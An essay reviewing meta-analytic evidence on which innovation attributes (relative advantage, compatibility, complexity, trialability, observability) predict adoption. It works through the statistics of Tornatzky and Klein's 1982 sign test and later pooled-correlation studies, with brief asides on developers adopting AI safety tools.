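# Which innovation attributes predict adoption: the meta-analytic evidence and what it implies for AI safety methods

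## The five attributes and how their effect on adoption is tested

Diffusion of innovations is the social science of how new ideas, practices and products spread. Much of the early research studied American farmers' slow adoption of hybrid seed corn, and later research covered medicine, schools, family planning and office computers. The field's best-known theory comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, author of *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Rogers proposed that how quickly an innovation spreads depends largely on five of its attributes, as potential adopters perceive them.

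An AI safety method is a technique, tool or procedure meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, and it has no effect until developers use it. Its designers decide how much it will disrupt developers' routines, how long it takes to learn and whether developers can try it on one project first. Research on adoption could guide those decisions, but only if its evidence concerns the effect of an innovation's design. Whether it does depends on how researchers have tested the theory.

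### The attributes

In the fifth edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) defines an innovation as any idea, practice or object that seems new to the person or organisation that might take it up, so it can be decades old. Adoption is the decision to make full use of it.

*Relative advantage* is the degree to which people perceive an innovation as better than the idea it replaces. This often includes money, but Rogers also counts convenience, satisfaction and social prestige. A pocket calculator cost about $250 in 1972 and about $10 a few years later, so its advantage over older ways of doing sums grew greatly even though its functions stayed the same. In software, a test runner that finishes in two minutes has a relative advantage over one that takes twenty. Preventive innovations such as seat belts have low perceived relative advantage because their benefit comes at some unknown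 time in the future.

*Compatibility* is the degree to which potential adopters see the innovation as consistent with their existing values, past experiences and needs. In Rogers's main example, a health worker spent two years trying to persuade housewives in the Peruvian village of Los Molinas to boil their drinking water. She visited every home several times, and 21 families 15 to 25 times each, but only 11 of about 200 families took up the practice. Local custom classed boiled water as "hot" and therefore fit only for the sick, and talk of germs did not change that belief. Similarly, a code checker that posts its warnings on the review page a software team already reads fits the team's habits better than one that needs a separate login and dashboard.

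*Complexity* is how difficult people perceive the innovation to be to understand and use. It is the only one of the five attributes expected to slow adoption, so its correlation with adoption should be negative. Rogers contrasts television, which required only the ability to turn a knob, with the card game canasta, which people had to learn in detail from other players. A programmer can use a spelling checker at once but must learn a new formal language to use a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs about code).

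*Trialability* is the degree to which people can experiment with an innovation on a limited basis. In their 1943 study of hybrid corn in Iowa, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross found that every farmer they interviewed had first sown the new seed on part of his land. Developers can similarly try a linter, a program that flags suspect code, on a single folder. A new version-control system is much harder to try on a small scale because the whole team has to switch on the same day.

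*Observability* is the degree to which other people can see an innovation's results. Some California blocks had three or four solar water heaters while many others had none, which Rogers reads as evidence that neighbours had seen them. Everyone who loads a website can see that it has become faster, but only the people who maintain it can see that its code is tidier. Rogers expects innovations that consist mostly of information to spread slowly because their results are harder for others to see.

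Rogers considers relative advantage and compatibility the most important of the five attributes. In a 1982 meta-analysis, Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein gave complexity similar importance.

### Why perception counts

All five attributes are defined by what potential adopters perceive, which can differ widely from the measured facts. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795, almost two centuries after Lancaster's voyage. Its officers had rival remedies to choose from, each with its own supporters, and James Lind, the physician who later confirmed Lancaster's result, had little standing in naval medicine.

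Perception also explains why one group may accept an innovation that another rejects. Rogers (1983), in the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, retells a study of what happened when Spanish priests brought Catholicism to the Eastern and Western Pueblo Indians in Arizona and New Mexico. The Eastern Pueblos, whose families were organised around the father, accepted a religion with a male deity fairly readily, while the Western Pueblos, whose beliefs centred on the mother, rejected it by force.

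Compatibility depends on both the innovation and the adopter. For example, a tool that blocks any code change until automated tests pass adds little to the routine of a team that already writes tests and reviews every change. A research group that works in throwaway scripts has no tests to run, so it would also have to start writing them, which is a much larger change than adopting the tool. Researchers therefore cannot judge compatibility from the tool's specifications alone and have to ask the people who would use it.

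### The typical study

Most researchers test these effects with a questionnaire. They choose one innovation and a group of people who could use it, and give each person a list of statements to agree or disagree with, several for each attribute. A person's compatibility score, for example, is the average of their answers to the compatibility statements. The researchers also measure the outcome, which may be the person's intention to adopt, a report of having adopted or, more rarely, a record of use. They then correlate each attribute score with the outcome across all respondents.

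The best-known questionnaire for information technology comes from Moore and Benbasat (1991), in *Development of an Instrument to Measure the Perceptions of Adopting an Information Technology Innovation*. They built it because earlier studies had produced mixed and inconclusive results, which they blamed partly on weak theory and poor definitions. The innovation they studied was the personal workstation, in effect a desktop computer. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as that a workstation lets them get tasks done more quickly (relative advantage), fits the way they like to work (compatibility) and is easy to learn to operate (ease of use). Moore and Benbasat also divided some of Rogers's attributes. They split observability into visibility (whether people see the innovation around them) and result demonstrability (whether a user could explain to others what it achieved),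 and they made the prestige part of relative advantage a separate scale called image.

Many studies use different names for two of the attributes. The technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, explains the use of a computer system by its perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Venkatesh and colleagues (2003) note that Moore and Benbasat adapted Davis's items for usefulness and ease of use to measure relative advantage and complexity. Reviewers commonly match the terms in the same way. Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams (2014), in *Innovation Adoption Attributes*, report that researchers use usefulness and relative advantage interchangeably and regard ease of use as the opposite of complexity. A correlation of +0.3 for ease of use therefore counts as −0.3 for complexity.

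Usefulness matches relative advantage less closely than ease of use matches complexity. Rogers defined relative advantage by comparison with whatever the innovation replaces, but a person can find a system useful and still prefer the old one. Usefulness at work also leaves out prestige and some kinds of comfort. The two attributes are not independent. In some of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, ease of use affected adoption only by making a system seem more useful.

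People do not always distinguish between the attributes. When Holloway surveyed one hundred high-school principals in 1977 using Rogers's scheme, relative advantage and compatibility tended to overlap, and status emerged as a sixth dimension. Such overlap makes it hard to tell which attribute is responsible for an effect.

The timing of measurement is a bigger problem. Of 71 studies of ease of use that Kapoor and colleagues collected, about 90 percent were retrospective, meaning they measured perceptions after people had already decided whether to adopt. Rogers had called this "postdiction" three decades earlier, and wanted researchers to measure perceptions of the attributes first and record adoption later. Ostlund had already done this in 1974, gathering ratings of consumer products before they reached the market and using them to predict which would sell.

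The order matters because use changes opinions. *IT Adoption Across Time* (Karahanna, Straub and Chervany, 1999) compared potential adopters of an information technology with its current users. Potential adopters' attitudes depended on many perceptions, including ease of use, visibility and the chance to try the technology out, while only usefulness and image mattered among users. A survey of current users could lead a designer to dismiss trialability, even though it had mattered to the same people a year before.

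### Correlations and how to pool them

A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two scores follow a straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of variance explained, which is the proportion of the differences in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. The last column below shows what percentage of respondents who rate an attribute above the median are also above the median on adoption, assuming both scores follow a bell curve. With no correlation, it would be 50 percent.

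| Correlation | Variance explained | High raters who are also in the upper half on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |

Researchers call these correlations small, medium and large, following a convention of the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Even a large correlation leaves many exceptions, and none of the three shows that the attribute caused the adoption.

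A meta-analysis combines the correlations from many studies. The usual method weights each by its number of respondents, because small samples produce more erratic results:

pooled *r* = Σ(*n* × *r*) / Σ*n*

Suppose one study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.60 and another of 450 people finds 0.30. The plain average is 0.45, but the average weighted by sample size is 0.33, close to the larger study's result.

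Some meta-analysts also correct for unreliable measures. When people answer inconsistently, the noise in their scores pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. With an observed correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.8 on both sides, the corrected figure is 0.30 / 0.8, or about 0.38. This estimates how strongly the underlying perceptions and decisions go together. Because the correction makes correlations larger, a corrected result from one meta-analysis is not comparable with an uncorrected result from another. Weigel, Hazen and colleagues (2014), in *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems*, for example, used a "bare-bones" method, which allows for sampling error but not for noise in the measures. They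 also merged intention and actual adoption into a single outcome, "adoption propensity".

Weigel and colleagues report two kinds of interval for pooled correlations, and the two can differ widely. The 95 percent confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average correlation. The 80 percent credibility interval estimates how much the true correlation varies from one setting to another.

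Suppose a meta-analysis covers 25 studies with 200 respondents each and finds a mean correlation of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between studies. The standard error of the mean is 0.20 / √25 = 0.04, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.48. For the credibility interval, the analyst first removes the variation that chance alone would produce. Subtracting its variance, roughly (1 − 0.40²)² / 199 = 0.0035, from the observed variance of 0.04 leaves a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the 80 percent credibility interval runs from 0.16 to 0.64. The mean is estimated precisely, but in about one setting in ten the true correlation would be below 0.16, which is too weak to be of much use for prediction. More studies would narrow the confidence interval but leave the credibility interval about as wide as before. The credibility interval should therefore matter more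 to someone interested in a single team of developers.

### Rogers's claim about variance

Rogers wrote in 1983, based on a table of earlier studies, that the five attributes explain 49 to 87 percent of the variance in rates of adoption. *Dissemination effort, innovation attributes, and variations in innovation dissemination rate* cites this range from the 1995 edition of his book. Legal Evolution (2017), a publication on change in the legal industry, quotes it from page 221 of the 2003 edition and therefore advises innovators to concentrate on the five attributes.

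Those figures are very high, equivalent to multiple correlations (the correlation between the outcome and the best combination of all five attributes) of 0.70 to 0.93. But Rogers acknowledged that most of the respondents in these studies were commercial farmers in the United States. The figures also don't come from a test of the attributes against the four other groups of influences in Rogers's scheme: who makes the decision, which channels carry the news, what the social system is like and how hard promoters push. For instance, American towns fluoridated their water faster when a mayor or city manager decided than when the public voted, regardless of what people thought of fluoride. Legal Evolution describes the diagram of this scheme as presenting a regression model, but Rogers wrote that very little research had tried to determine how much each group contributes.

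The range refers to variance in rates of adoption, and that matters more than its size. The rate of adoption is how fast the members of a group take up an innovation, usually measured as the number who do so in a given period. Each innovation has one such rate, so the variance is *between innovations*, for example in how fast hybrid corn spread compared with some other farm practice. The typical questionnaire study covers only one innovation, so its variance is *between people*, for example in why one person took up the workstation and a colleague did not.

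Results of the first kind tend to be higher for reasons that have little to do with how strongly the attributes affect adoption. Each data point is one innovation, with ratings averaged across many people, so individual quirks cancel out. There are often few innovations, and five predictors can fit a few points well by chance. With 21 innovations and five attributes unrelated to adoption, a regression would still explain a quarter of the variance on average.

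The two kinds of result can contradict each other. If every developer finds tool A simple and tool B baffling, and A spreads quickly while B hardly spreads at all, complexity may account for the whole difference between the tools. Yet a survey about A alone would find no correlation between complexity and adoption, because everyone gave A the same rating. If instead experience makes some developers find A simpler, and those developers adopt it more often, the survey would find a strong correlation, even though a simpler version of A might win no new users.

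Rogers used this distinction to criticize the economist Zvi Griliches, who had explained about 30 percent of the variation in the spread of hybrid corn by its profitability. Rogers objected that Griliches had used figures for whole districts and states, and so could not claim that the result would hold for individual farmers. The same objection applies to anyone who applies the 49 to 87 percent figure to individual developers, and the reverse objection applies to anyone who uses a survey of individuals to choose between two designs.

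A designer needs the second inference, but the literature supports it less directly than its volume suggests. Rogers noted in 1983 that researchers had put much more effort into studying differences between people than differences between innovations. In farming, where research on adoption is oldest, Montes de Oca Munguia, Pannell and Llewellyn (2020) found in *The adopter versus the technology* that the research had still not converged on a consistent explanation of why farmers adopt. Batz and colleagues (1999) pointed out that the main theories all assume that a technology's characteristics determine its spread, but few statistical models include those characteristics. They compared dairy farming technologies with one another and advised planners to favour those that lower risk and are less complex than the technologies they would replace.

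## The 1982 meta-analysis by Tornatzky and Klein

By the end of the 1970s researchers had published dozens of studies of innovation attributes, and the results often conflicted. Downs and Mohr had argued in 1976 that researchers should expect this, because an attribute's effect depends on the organisation considering the innovation, and the same relationship is therefore unlikely to hold across many organisations. Vagnani and Volpe (2017) summarise this argument in *Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations*.

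Tornatzky and Klein (1982), in *Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation*, reviewed 75 articles on how an innovation's characteristics relate to its adoption or its implementation (how far people use it after deciding to adopt it). They compared the articles' methods with those of a hypothetical ideal study, then tested statistically how consistent the findings were.

Tornatzky and Klein listed 30 attributes, which included Rogers's five as well as cost, riskiness, reliability, scientific status and "mechanical attraction". Many of the other 25 look like parts of Rogers's five. Profitability, saving of time, saving of discomfort and social approval belong to relative advantage as Rogers defines it. Divisibility is close to trialability, and communicability to observability. Splitting the attributes this finely leaves fewer studies for each one, because a study of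 profitability, for example, doesn't count toward relative advantage.

### The ideal study

In *Rogers' Innovation Adoption Attributes*, Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams (2014) list the seven features of Tornatzky and Klein's ideal study and give the reasons for them.

The ideal study is predictive, meaning that researchers measure people's perceptions of an innovation before they decide whether to adopt it, so that the decision cannot influence the perceptions. It measures implementation as well as adoption, because adopters differ in what they do afterwards. For example, two software teams may both install a security scanner, but one may read its warnings while the other mutes them. A study that records only adoption would record the same result for both teams.

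The ideal study collects quantitative data, using measures that other researchers could repeat. Participants rate the innovation themselves, whereas in many studies the researchers had inferred how complex or compatible it was. The ideal study also covers more than one attribute, so that researchers can compare their effects.

It also covers several innovations, so that the findings generalise beyond a single product. This may be the most valuable feature for a designer, because it allows comparisons between innovations as well as between people.

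Finally, the adopters must be organisations. Tornatzky and Klein include this requirement because they are interested in how organisations innovate, and meeting it doesn't generally make a study better. If individual programmers choose their own linters, the relevant study is one of individual programmers.

The 75 articles fell well short of this design. Kapoor and colleagues report that most were retrospective, especially the studies of communicability. Every study of social approval examined adoption but not implementation. The older literature did better on the number of innovations studied. Most social-approval studies covered ten or more, and studies of cost also tended to include many. Tornatzky and Klein also complained that "complexity" was not specific enough, since an innovation can be hard to install, understand or use every day.

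Tornatzky and Klein's analysis suffered most from incomplete reporting in the studies they reviewed. They found 21 studies of complexity, but Weigel and colleagues note that only seven contained enough data to extract a correlation.

### The sign test, step by step

For each attribute, Tornatzky and Klein counted the positive and negative correlations with adoption that the studies provided. They then calculated the probability of a split at least that uneven if the two signs were equally likely. This probability is the *p* value, and by convention a result is statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05.

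With *n* studies there are 2ⁿ equally likely sequences of signs. The number of sequences with exactly *i* results in the expected direction is C(*n*, *i*), the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. If *k* studies had the expected sign, then:

*p* = [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k*+1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

All five usable studies of relative advantage found a positive correlation. Only one of the 32 possible sequences of signs is all positive, so *p* = 1/32 = 0.031.

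For complexity, six of the seven usable studies found the expected negative correlation. Of the 128 possible combinations of signs, seven have exactly six negatives and one has seven, so *p* = (7 + 1)/128 = 0.0625, printed as 0.062.

For compatibility, the published figures are 13 usable studies and a *p* value of 0.046. The number of positive results follows from these, because only one count fits:

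- 9 positive: (715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 = 1,093 / 8,192 = 0.133
- 10 positive: (286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 = 378 / 8,192 = 0.046
- 11 positive: (78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 = 92 / 8,192 = 0.011

Ten of the 13 studies must therefore have found a positive correlation, and three did not.

| Attribute | Usable studies | Expected sign | Share | One-sided *p* | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
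| Relative advantage | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| Compatibility | 13 | 10 | 77% | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| Complexity | 7 | 6 | 86% | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The published *p* values match one-sided tests, which count only the splits that favour the theory. That is defensible because Rogers had predicted the direction of each effect. A two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the opposite direction, which doubles each *p* value, and none of the three attributes is then significant.

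### How much the result can support

The most cited finding in this field is that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity have the most consistent links with adoption. This finding is based on 25 correlations, some of which may come from the same article. The link with complexity was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even on the one-sided test.

With so few studies, a single result could have changed whether an attribute was statistically significant. If one of the five relative-advantage studies had found a negative correlation, *p* would have been 6/32, or 0.19. If Tornatzky and Klein had found one more complexity study with a negative correlation, *p* would have been 9/256, or 0.035, and complexity would have been significant.

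The *p* values also can't be used to rank the attributes. The expected sign appeared in 86 percent of the studies of complexity and 77 percent of those of compatibility, but compatibility has the lower *p* value because it had almost twice as many studies. Some later researchers treat complexity as the weakest predictor because its *p* value is the highest of the three. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the underlying share of studies with the expected sign run from 48 to 100 percent for relative advantage, from 46 to 95 percent for compatibility and from 42 to nearly 100 percent for complexity. These overlap so much that any of the three could be the most consistent.

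The test was also likely to miss real effects. If three-quarters of all studies of an attribute would find the expected sign, the attribute would pass the one-sided test 58 percent of the time with 13 studies, 24 percent with five, and only 13 percent with seven. The chance is so low with seven because an attribute fails even if six of the seven studies find the expected sign. Complexity's near miss is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't predict adoption.

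A sign test also ignores the size of the correlations. Five correlations of 0.02 would give the same *p* value as five of 0.60, although the first set would be useless for predicting adoption. Four correlations of 0.60 and one of −0.01 would fail the test. The test ignores sample size too, so a survey of 40 people counts as much as a survey of 4,000.

In this respect the method is only one step beyond what the methodologists Cook and Leviton call a "box count", in which a reviewer sorts studies into those that confirm a relationship and those that disconfirm it, then accepts the conclusion of the larger group. Tornatzky and Klein added a binomial probability to the count. Most researchers now use "meta-analysis" to mean a method that also takes into account the size of each study's result. Weigel and colleagues blur this difference when they compare their pooled correlations with the "effect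 sizes" of 1982. The 1982 figures they reprint are only numbers of studies and *p* values, neither of which is an effect size.

The selection of studies may also have biased the count. Fourteen of the 21 complexity studies were excluded because they reported too little to be counted, and researchers may be more inclined to report a correlation in full when it comes out as they hoped. Journals also prefer significant results. Both tendencies would make the published signs look more consistent than the underlying relationships are.

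Too few studies supplied usable data to calculate a result for trialability or observability, so their absence from the three attributes the 1982 paper is known for doesn't mean they were tested and failed. The one-sided test cannot reach significance with fewer than five studies, however strong the effect, because even four positive results out of four give *p* = 1/16, or 0.0625. The paper is therefore no reason for a designer to skip a trial version. Weigel and colleagues later averaged 11 correlations for each attribute, and both averages were positive and somewhat larger in size than the one for complexity. In the organisational studies that Vagnani and Volpe pooled, however, trialability had the weakest correlation of the five attributes.

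### The same approach on work from 1996 to 2011

Three decades later Kapoor and colleagues applied Tornatzky and Klein's approach to newer research. They searched for publications from 1996 to mid-2011 that cited Rogers's book, found 2,073 and could download 1,365. From this pool they wrote two reviews, one on Rogers's five attributes and one on 28 others. The 28 were the remaining 25 from the 1982 list plus three that Moore and Benbasat had added in 1991: image, voluntariness (how free people feel to refuse an innovation) and result demonstrability.

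The review of the 28 further attributes covers 129 publications, although its abstract gives a total of 223. Seventeen of the attributes, including flexibility, reliability, profitability and saving of time, appeared in none of the 129. All 17 came from the 1982 list, so researchers had abandoned about two-thirds of the attributes that Tornatzky and Klein had added to Rogers's five.

People presumably still care whether a tool is reliable or saves them time, but researchers probably now measure these things under other names. Moore and Benbasat's scale for relative advantage, for example, includes a statement about getting tasks done more quickly. Researchers lose some detail by using fewer terms, because a high score for relative advantage doesn't show whether people valued the tool's speed, reliability or price.

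Eight of the 28 attributes had ten or more studies. Ease of use had the most, with 71, followed by image with 37 and cost with 29. About 90 percent of the ease-of-use studies and 93 percent of the cost studies were retrospective. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that seven of the eight attributes were significantly related to adoption, and that riskiness fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.083).

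Those *p* values deserve little weight. Kapoor and colleagues averaged the *p* values that the individual studies had reported, but described the results as binomial probabilities, like those in the 1982 meta-analysis. The results are too low to be binomial probabilities. They give *p* = 0.01 for social approval from three studies, but the lowest value three signs can produce is 1/8, or 0.125. For visibility they give 0.004 from five studies, but the lowest value five signs can produce is 0.031.

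An average of *p* values does not measure the combined evidence. If five independent studies each find an effect in the same direction at *p* = 0.10, the average is still 0.10, but Fisher's method, a standard way to combine *p* values, gives about 0.01. A single outlier can also dominate the average. Nine studies at 0.01 and one at 0.90 average 0.099, which would look nonsignificant.

More usefully, Kapoor and colleagues read the individual studies and found that in most of those on e-government (public services delivered online), ease of use had no significant effect on adoption. Rokhman, who studied Indonesia, suggested that people were by then so used to the internet that they no longer considered ease of use. If so, ratings of ease hardly varied, and the result does not show that a government could safely make its website harder to use.

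### Rogers's own five attributes

The companion review of Rogers's five attributes covers 226 publications. Nearly all of them discuss compatibility, but few report the statistics needed for a meta-analysis.

| Attribute | Studies | With usable statistics | Average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 216 | 42 | 0.021 |
| Compatibility | 225 | 43 | 0.033 |
| Complexity | 209 | 29 | 0.071 |
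| Trialability | 141 | 7 | 0.26 |
| Observability | 142 | 5 | 0.51 |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the first three attributes are significantly related to adoption and that trialability and observability are not. This seems to be only weak confirmation of the 1982 result, despite the far larger amount of data. The last column again holds averages of *p* values, and they count complexity as significant at 0.071, which is above the usual threshold. The findings on trialability and observability come from seven and five studies respectively, about as little evidence as Tornatzky and Klein had for relative advantage.

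The two reviews also use a different statistic from the one Tornatzky and Klein counted. Kapoor and colleagues collected regression coefficients, which estimate how adoption varies with one attribute when the other attributes in the model stay fixed. Because people's ratings of the attributes are correlated, an attribute can have a clear positive correlation with adoption and still have a coefficient that is near zero or negative once the model includes relative advantage. The average coefficient of −0.25 that they report between observability and adoption is therefore not evidence that visible results discourage adoption.

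### Whether researchers took the advice

The companion review also indicates how far researchers moved towards the ideal study. The ranges below cover the studies of each of Rogers's five attributes.

| Feature of the ideal study | Share of studies with it, 1996–2011 |
|---|---|
| Perceptions measured before the decision | 11–14% |
| Implementation measured as well as adoption | 6–7% |
| Quantitative data | 50–60% |
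| Ratings from participants | 56–63% |
| More than one attribute | nearly all |
| More than one innovation | none |
| Organisations as adopters | about two-thirds |

Kapoor and colleagues credit the field with three of the seven features: quantitative data, several attributes and organisations as adopters. They fault it on participants' ratings because researchers inferred the attributes in 33 to 39 percent of studies, about the same share as those in which consumers or users rated them. This seems harsh, because employees and decision makers are participants too, and when they are included, as in the table, participants rated the attributes in a majority of studies.

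The verdict on the other three features is hard to dispute. Researchers followed the advice where it took little extra work. Adding another attribute to a questionnaire takes a few more statements, but prediction requires finding people before they decide and returning to them later, and measuring implementation requires following them for even longer.

The absence of studies with several innovations is the most striking failure, because many of the social-approval studies in the 1982 review covered ten or more. By this count, research had since moved away from the design that comes closest to a designer's question. The figure of zero cannot be quite right, however, because Kapoor and colleagues cite Damanpour and Schneider (2009) as an example of quantitative work, and their *Characteristics of innovation and innovation adoption in public organizations* covers 25 innovations in 725 American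 local governments. Kapoor and colleagues had one person code all 226 publications. Damanpour and Schneider also used data from a panel of experts, and found that the characteristics of both the innovations and the managers influenced adoption. They described such studies of organisations as scarce.

Tornatzky and Klein also advised researchers to reduce the number of attributes to the significant few, as Weigel and colleagues summarise it. Researchers readily followed this advice, often citing the 1982 paper as their reason to measure only relative advantage, compatibility and complexity. Kapoor and colleagues list many examples. Lai, who studied digital telephone networks in 1997, wrote that Tornatzky and Klein had found only these three relevant to adoption. A 2005 study of public management reform said that they had isolated the three from a list of thirty. Both studies mistook a shortage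 of data on trialability and observability for a finding against those attributes.

Researchers leave the two attributes out because there is little evidence for them, so little new evidence accumulates. This partly explains why there are just seven and five usable studies of them, compared with 42 of relative advantage.

Some researchers had their own reasons for leaving out an attribute. Hashem and Tann, who studied the adoption of the ISO 9000 quality standards in Egypt, left out trialability because a firm has to adopt the whole system and cannot test it in parts. That is sensible in a survey about one innovation, but trialability could still have affected the spread of ISO 9000, since being unable to try the standards first may have deterred many firms.

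## Meta-analyses that pool correlations

A sign count shows how often an attribute is associated with adoption, but not how strongly. By the 2010s, researchers had published enough correlations for meta-analysts to average them. The average correlations are moderate, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for relative advantage and compatibility and about −0.3 for complexity. The meta-analysts disagree about trialability. Nearly all the correlations they pooled come from surveys that each covered a single innovation.

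### Whose answers went into the averages

Weigel, Hazen and colleagues (2014), in *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior*, set out to update Tornatzky and Klein's 1982 analysis for information systems. They searched Google Scholar for works citing it, found 964, narrowed these to 477 and kept the 58 that met their criteria and reported the necessary correlations. The search misses any study that didn't cite the 1982 paper. It may also favour studies by researchers who already expected that paper's three attributes to matter.

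Many of the people in these 58 studies, such as bank customers, online shoppers and computer users, were deciding for themselves, though others answered for a firm. The inclusion criteria limited the sample to information technology, but the sample includes studies of landscaping services, consumer durables and the ISO 9000 quality standards.

Vagnani and Volpe pooled only studies of organisations. The 165 studies, published between 1995 and 2015, gave 986 correlations and a combined sample of 31,626. About 86 percent of the respondents were top managers, and the median organisation had 100 employees. About 46 percent of the studies came from Asia and 28 percent from North America. Two-thirds were about technical innovations such as design software, e-commerce and enterprise resource planning (software that manages a firm's accounts, stock and orders in one system). Only 5 percent covered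 more than one technology.

These averages therefore mostly describe what the heads of small and medium-sized firms thought of business software. They are a reasonable guide when an executive chooses a tool for a whole company. The 2014 sample is more relevant when engineers choose a tool for themselves, though it is still not a very close match.

The studies of organisations have the weaknesses that Tornatzky and Klein criticised. Most researchers measured perceptions and adoption at the same time, and about 31 percent of the organisations had already adopted the innovation. Only a quarter of the studies used random samples. Hardly any researchers checked whether adoption had shaped the perceptions.

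Vagnani, Gatti and Proietti (2019), in *A conceptual framework of the adoption of innovations in organizations*, later extended the collection to 185 studies from 42 countries. They had 155 correlations for relative advantage, against 153 two years earlier, and 67 for compatibility, against 68. Most of the data must be the same, so this is not an independent check on the earlier results. Even the 2014 and 2017 samples overlap a little, since both include Hashem and Tann's Egyptian survey on ISO 9000.

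### The averages

The table gives the average correlation with adoption, weighted by sample size, and the number of correlations in parentheses. "Corrected" figures are also adjusted for unreliable questionnaires.

| Attribute | Weigel and colleagues, uncorrected | Vagnani and Volpe, uncorrected | Vagnani and Volpe, corrected | Vagnani and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 0.42 (32) | 0.34 (153) | 0.39 | 0.39 (155) |
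| Compatibility | 0.43 (38) | 0.31 (68) | 0.36 | 0.36 (67) |
| Complexity | −0.28 (51) | −0.28 (90) | −0.33 | −0.32 (91) |
| Trialability | 0.32 (11) | 0.10 (20) | 0.11 | left out |
| Observability | 0.38 (11) | 0.25 (22) | 0.30 | left out |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns. Complexity has the same average correlation in both, but the other four attributes have weaker correlations in the organisational studies.

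Vagnani and Volpe conclude that attributes matter more to organisations than to individuals, though it would be easy to conclude the opposite. They compare their results with a 2011 meta-analysis of consumers by Arts, Frambach and Bijmolt, for which they report correlations of only 0.19 for relative advantage and 0.21 for compatibility. Whether the adopter is a person or a firm evidently doesn't determine how large the correlation will be.

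Relative advantage and compatibility lead in both samples, but third place is less clear. Vagnani and Volpe call an attribute "salient" if its corrected correlation exceeds 0.30 in size. Complexity passes and observability, at 0.30, just misses, so they put complexity third and present their result as agreeing with the 1982 one. Without the correction, only relative advantage and compatibility would pass. In the 2014 sample, observability and trialability both come ahead of complexity. The usual list of three leading attributes depends a good deal on this cut-off and on the shortage of data on observability and trialability.

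Weigel and colleagues report a "95% confidence interval" of 0.20 to 0.63 for relative advantage, which is surprisingly wide for 32 correlations and 7,303 respondents. Their intervals are this wide because the formula in their appendix always divides the variance between studies by four instead of by the number of studies. Each interval therefore covers about one standard deviation either side of the mean.

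The third column below replaces the four with the actual number of correlations.

| Attribute | Printed "95% confidence interval" | Recalculated | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.69 |
| Compatibility | 0.24 to 0.62 | 0.37 to 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.66 |
| Complexity | −0.54 to −0.03 | −0.35 to −0.21 | −0.60 to 0.04 |
| Trialability | 0.14 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.55 |
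| Observability | 0.16 to 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.51 | 0.09 to 0.66 |

The averages are more precise than the paper suggests. All five clearly differ from zero, and the average for complexity is probably smaller in magnitude than those for relative advantage and compatibility. The error doesn't affect the credibility intervals, which are still wide. A designer who expects a correlation of 0.42 between relative advantage and adoption could easily find one of 0.2 or 0.6 in a particular group of users.

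### Why the interval for complexity includes zero

Of the five credibility intervals, only the one for complexity includes zero (−0.60 to 0.04). Weigel and colleagues conclude that complexity is the only attribute whose correlation with adoption does not generalise across settings.

The interval is the mean plus or minus 1.28 times the estimated standard deviation between settings, which for complexity is 0.25:

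−0.28 ± 1.28 × 0.25 = −0.60 to 0.04

Complexity's interval includes zero because complexity has the smallest average correlation of the five attributes and its correlations vary the most. But the intervals for trialability and observability stop at 0.09, so a shift of about 0.1 would have made them include zero too. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, complexity has the unexpected sign in about 13 percent of settings, compared with about 4 percent for trialability and observability and 2 percent for relative advantage. The difference is real, but the labels "generalises" and "does not generalise" exaggerate it.

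The individual results vary widely. The correlation was −0.78 in a study of e-mail in China, −0.76 for an online tax system and −0.66 among online shoppers, but only −0.09 in a study of telemedicine and −0.05 in Damanpour and Schneider's study of American local governments. One possible reason is that computer skills, and therefore ratings of difficulty, vary more among the public than within a single profession. This can't fully explain the variation, because a study of software developers and a formal development method found −0.56.

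The organisational data reverse the verdict. Applying the same formula to the variances that Vagnani and Volpe print, before correction for unreliability, gives these approximate 80 percent intervals:

- complexity: −0.52 to −0.04
- trialability: −0.05 to 0.25

Here complexity's correlation with adoption keeps its sign, but trialability's correlation does not. Both results depend on which technologies and respondents were sampled, so neither is a general rule about the attribute.

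Weigel and colleagues also give practical advice that goes beyond their data. They suggest that chief information officers may gain little by making a system less complex, and would do better to improve employees' attitudes, perhaps by explaining the system's value. But the people in a correlation are mostly rating the same system, so the correlation does not measure what would happen if that system became simpler.

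### Why the results for trialability disagree

The average correlation for trialability is 0.32 in Weigel and colleagues' meta-analysis and 0.10 in the other (0.11 after correction). One study accounts for part of the gap. Ten of the 11 correlations that Weigel and colleagues averaged lie between 0.04 and 0.39. The remaining one is 0.70, from a survey of 666 people about mobile banking in Brazil. Weighting by sample size gives this survey a lot of influence. Without the survey, the average falls to 0.24.

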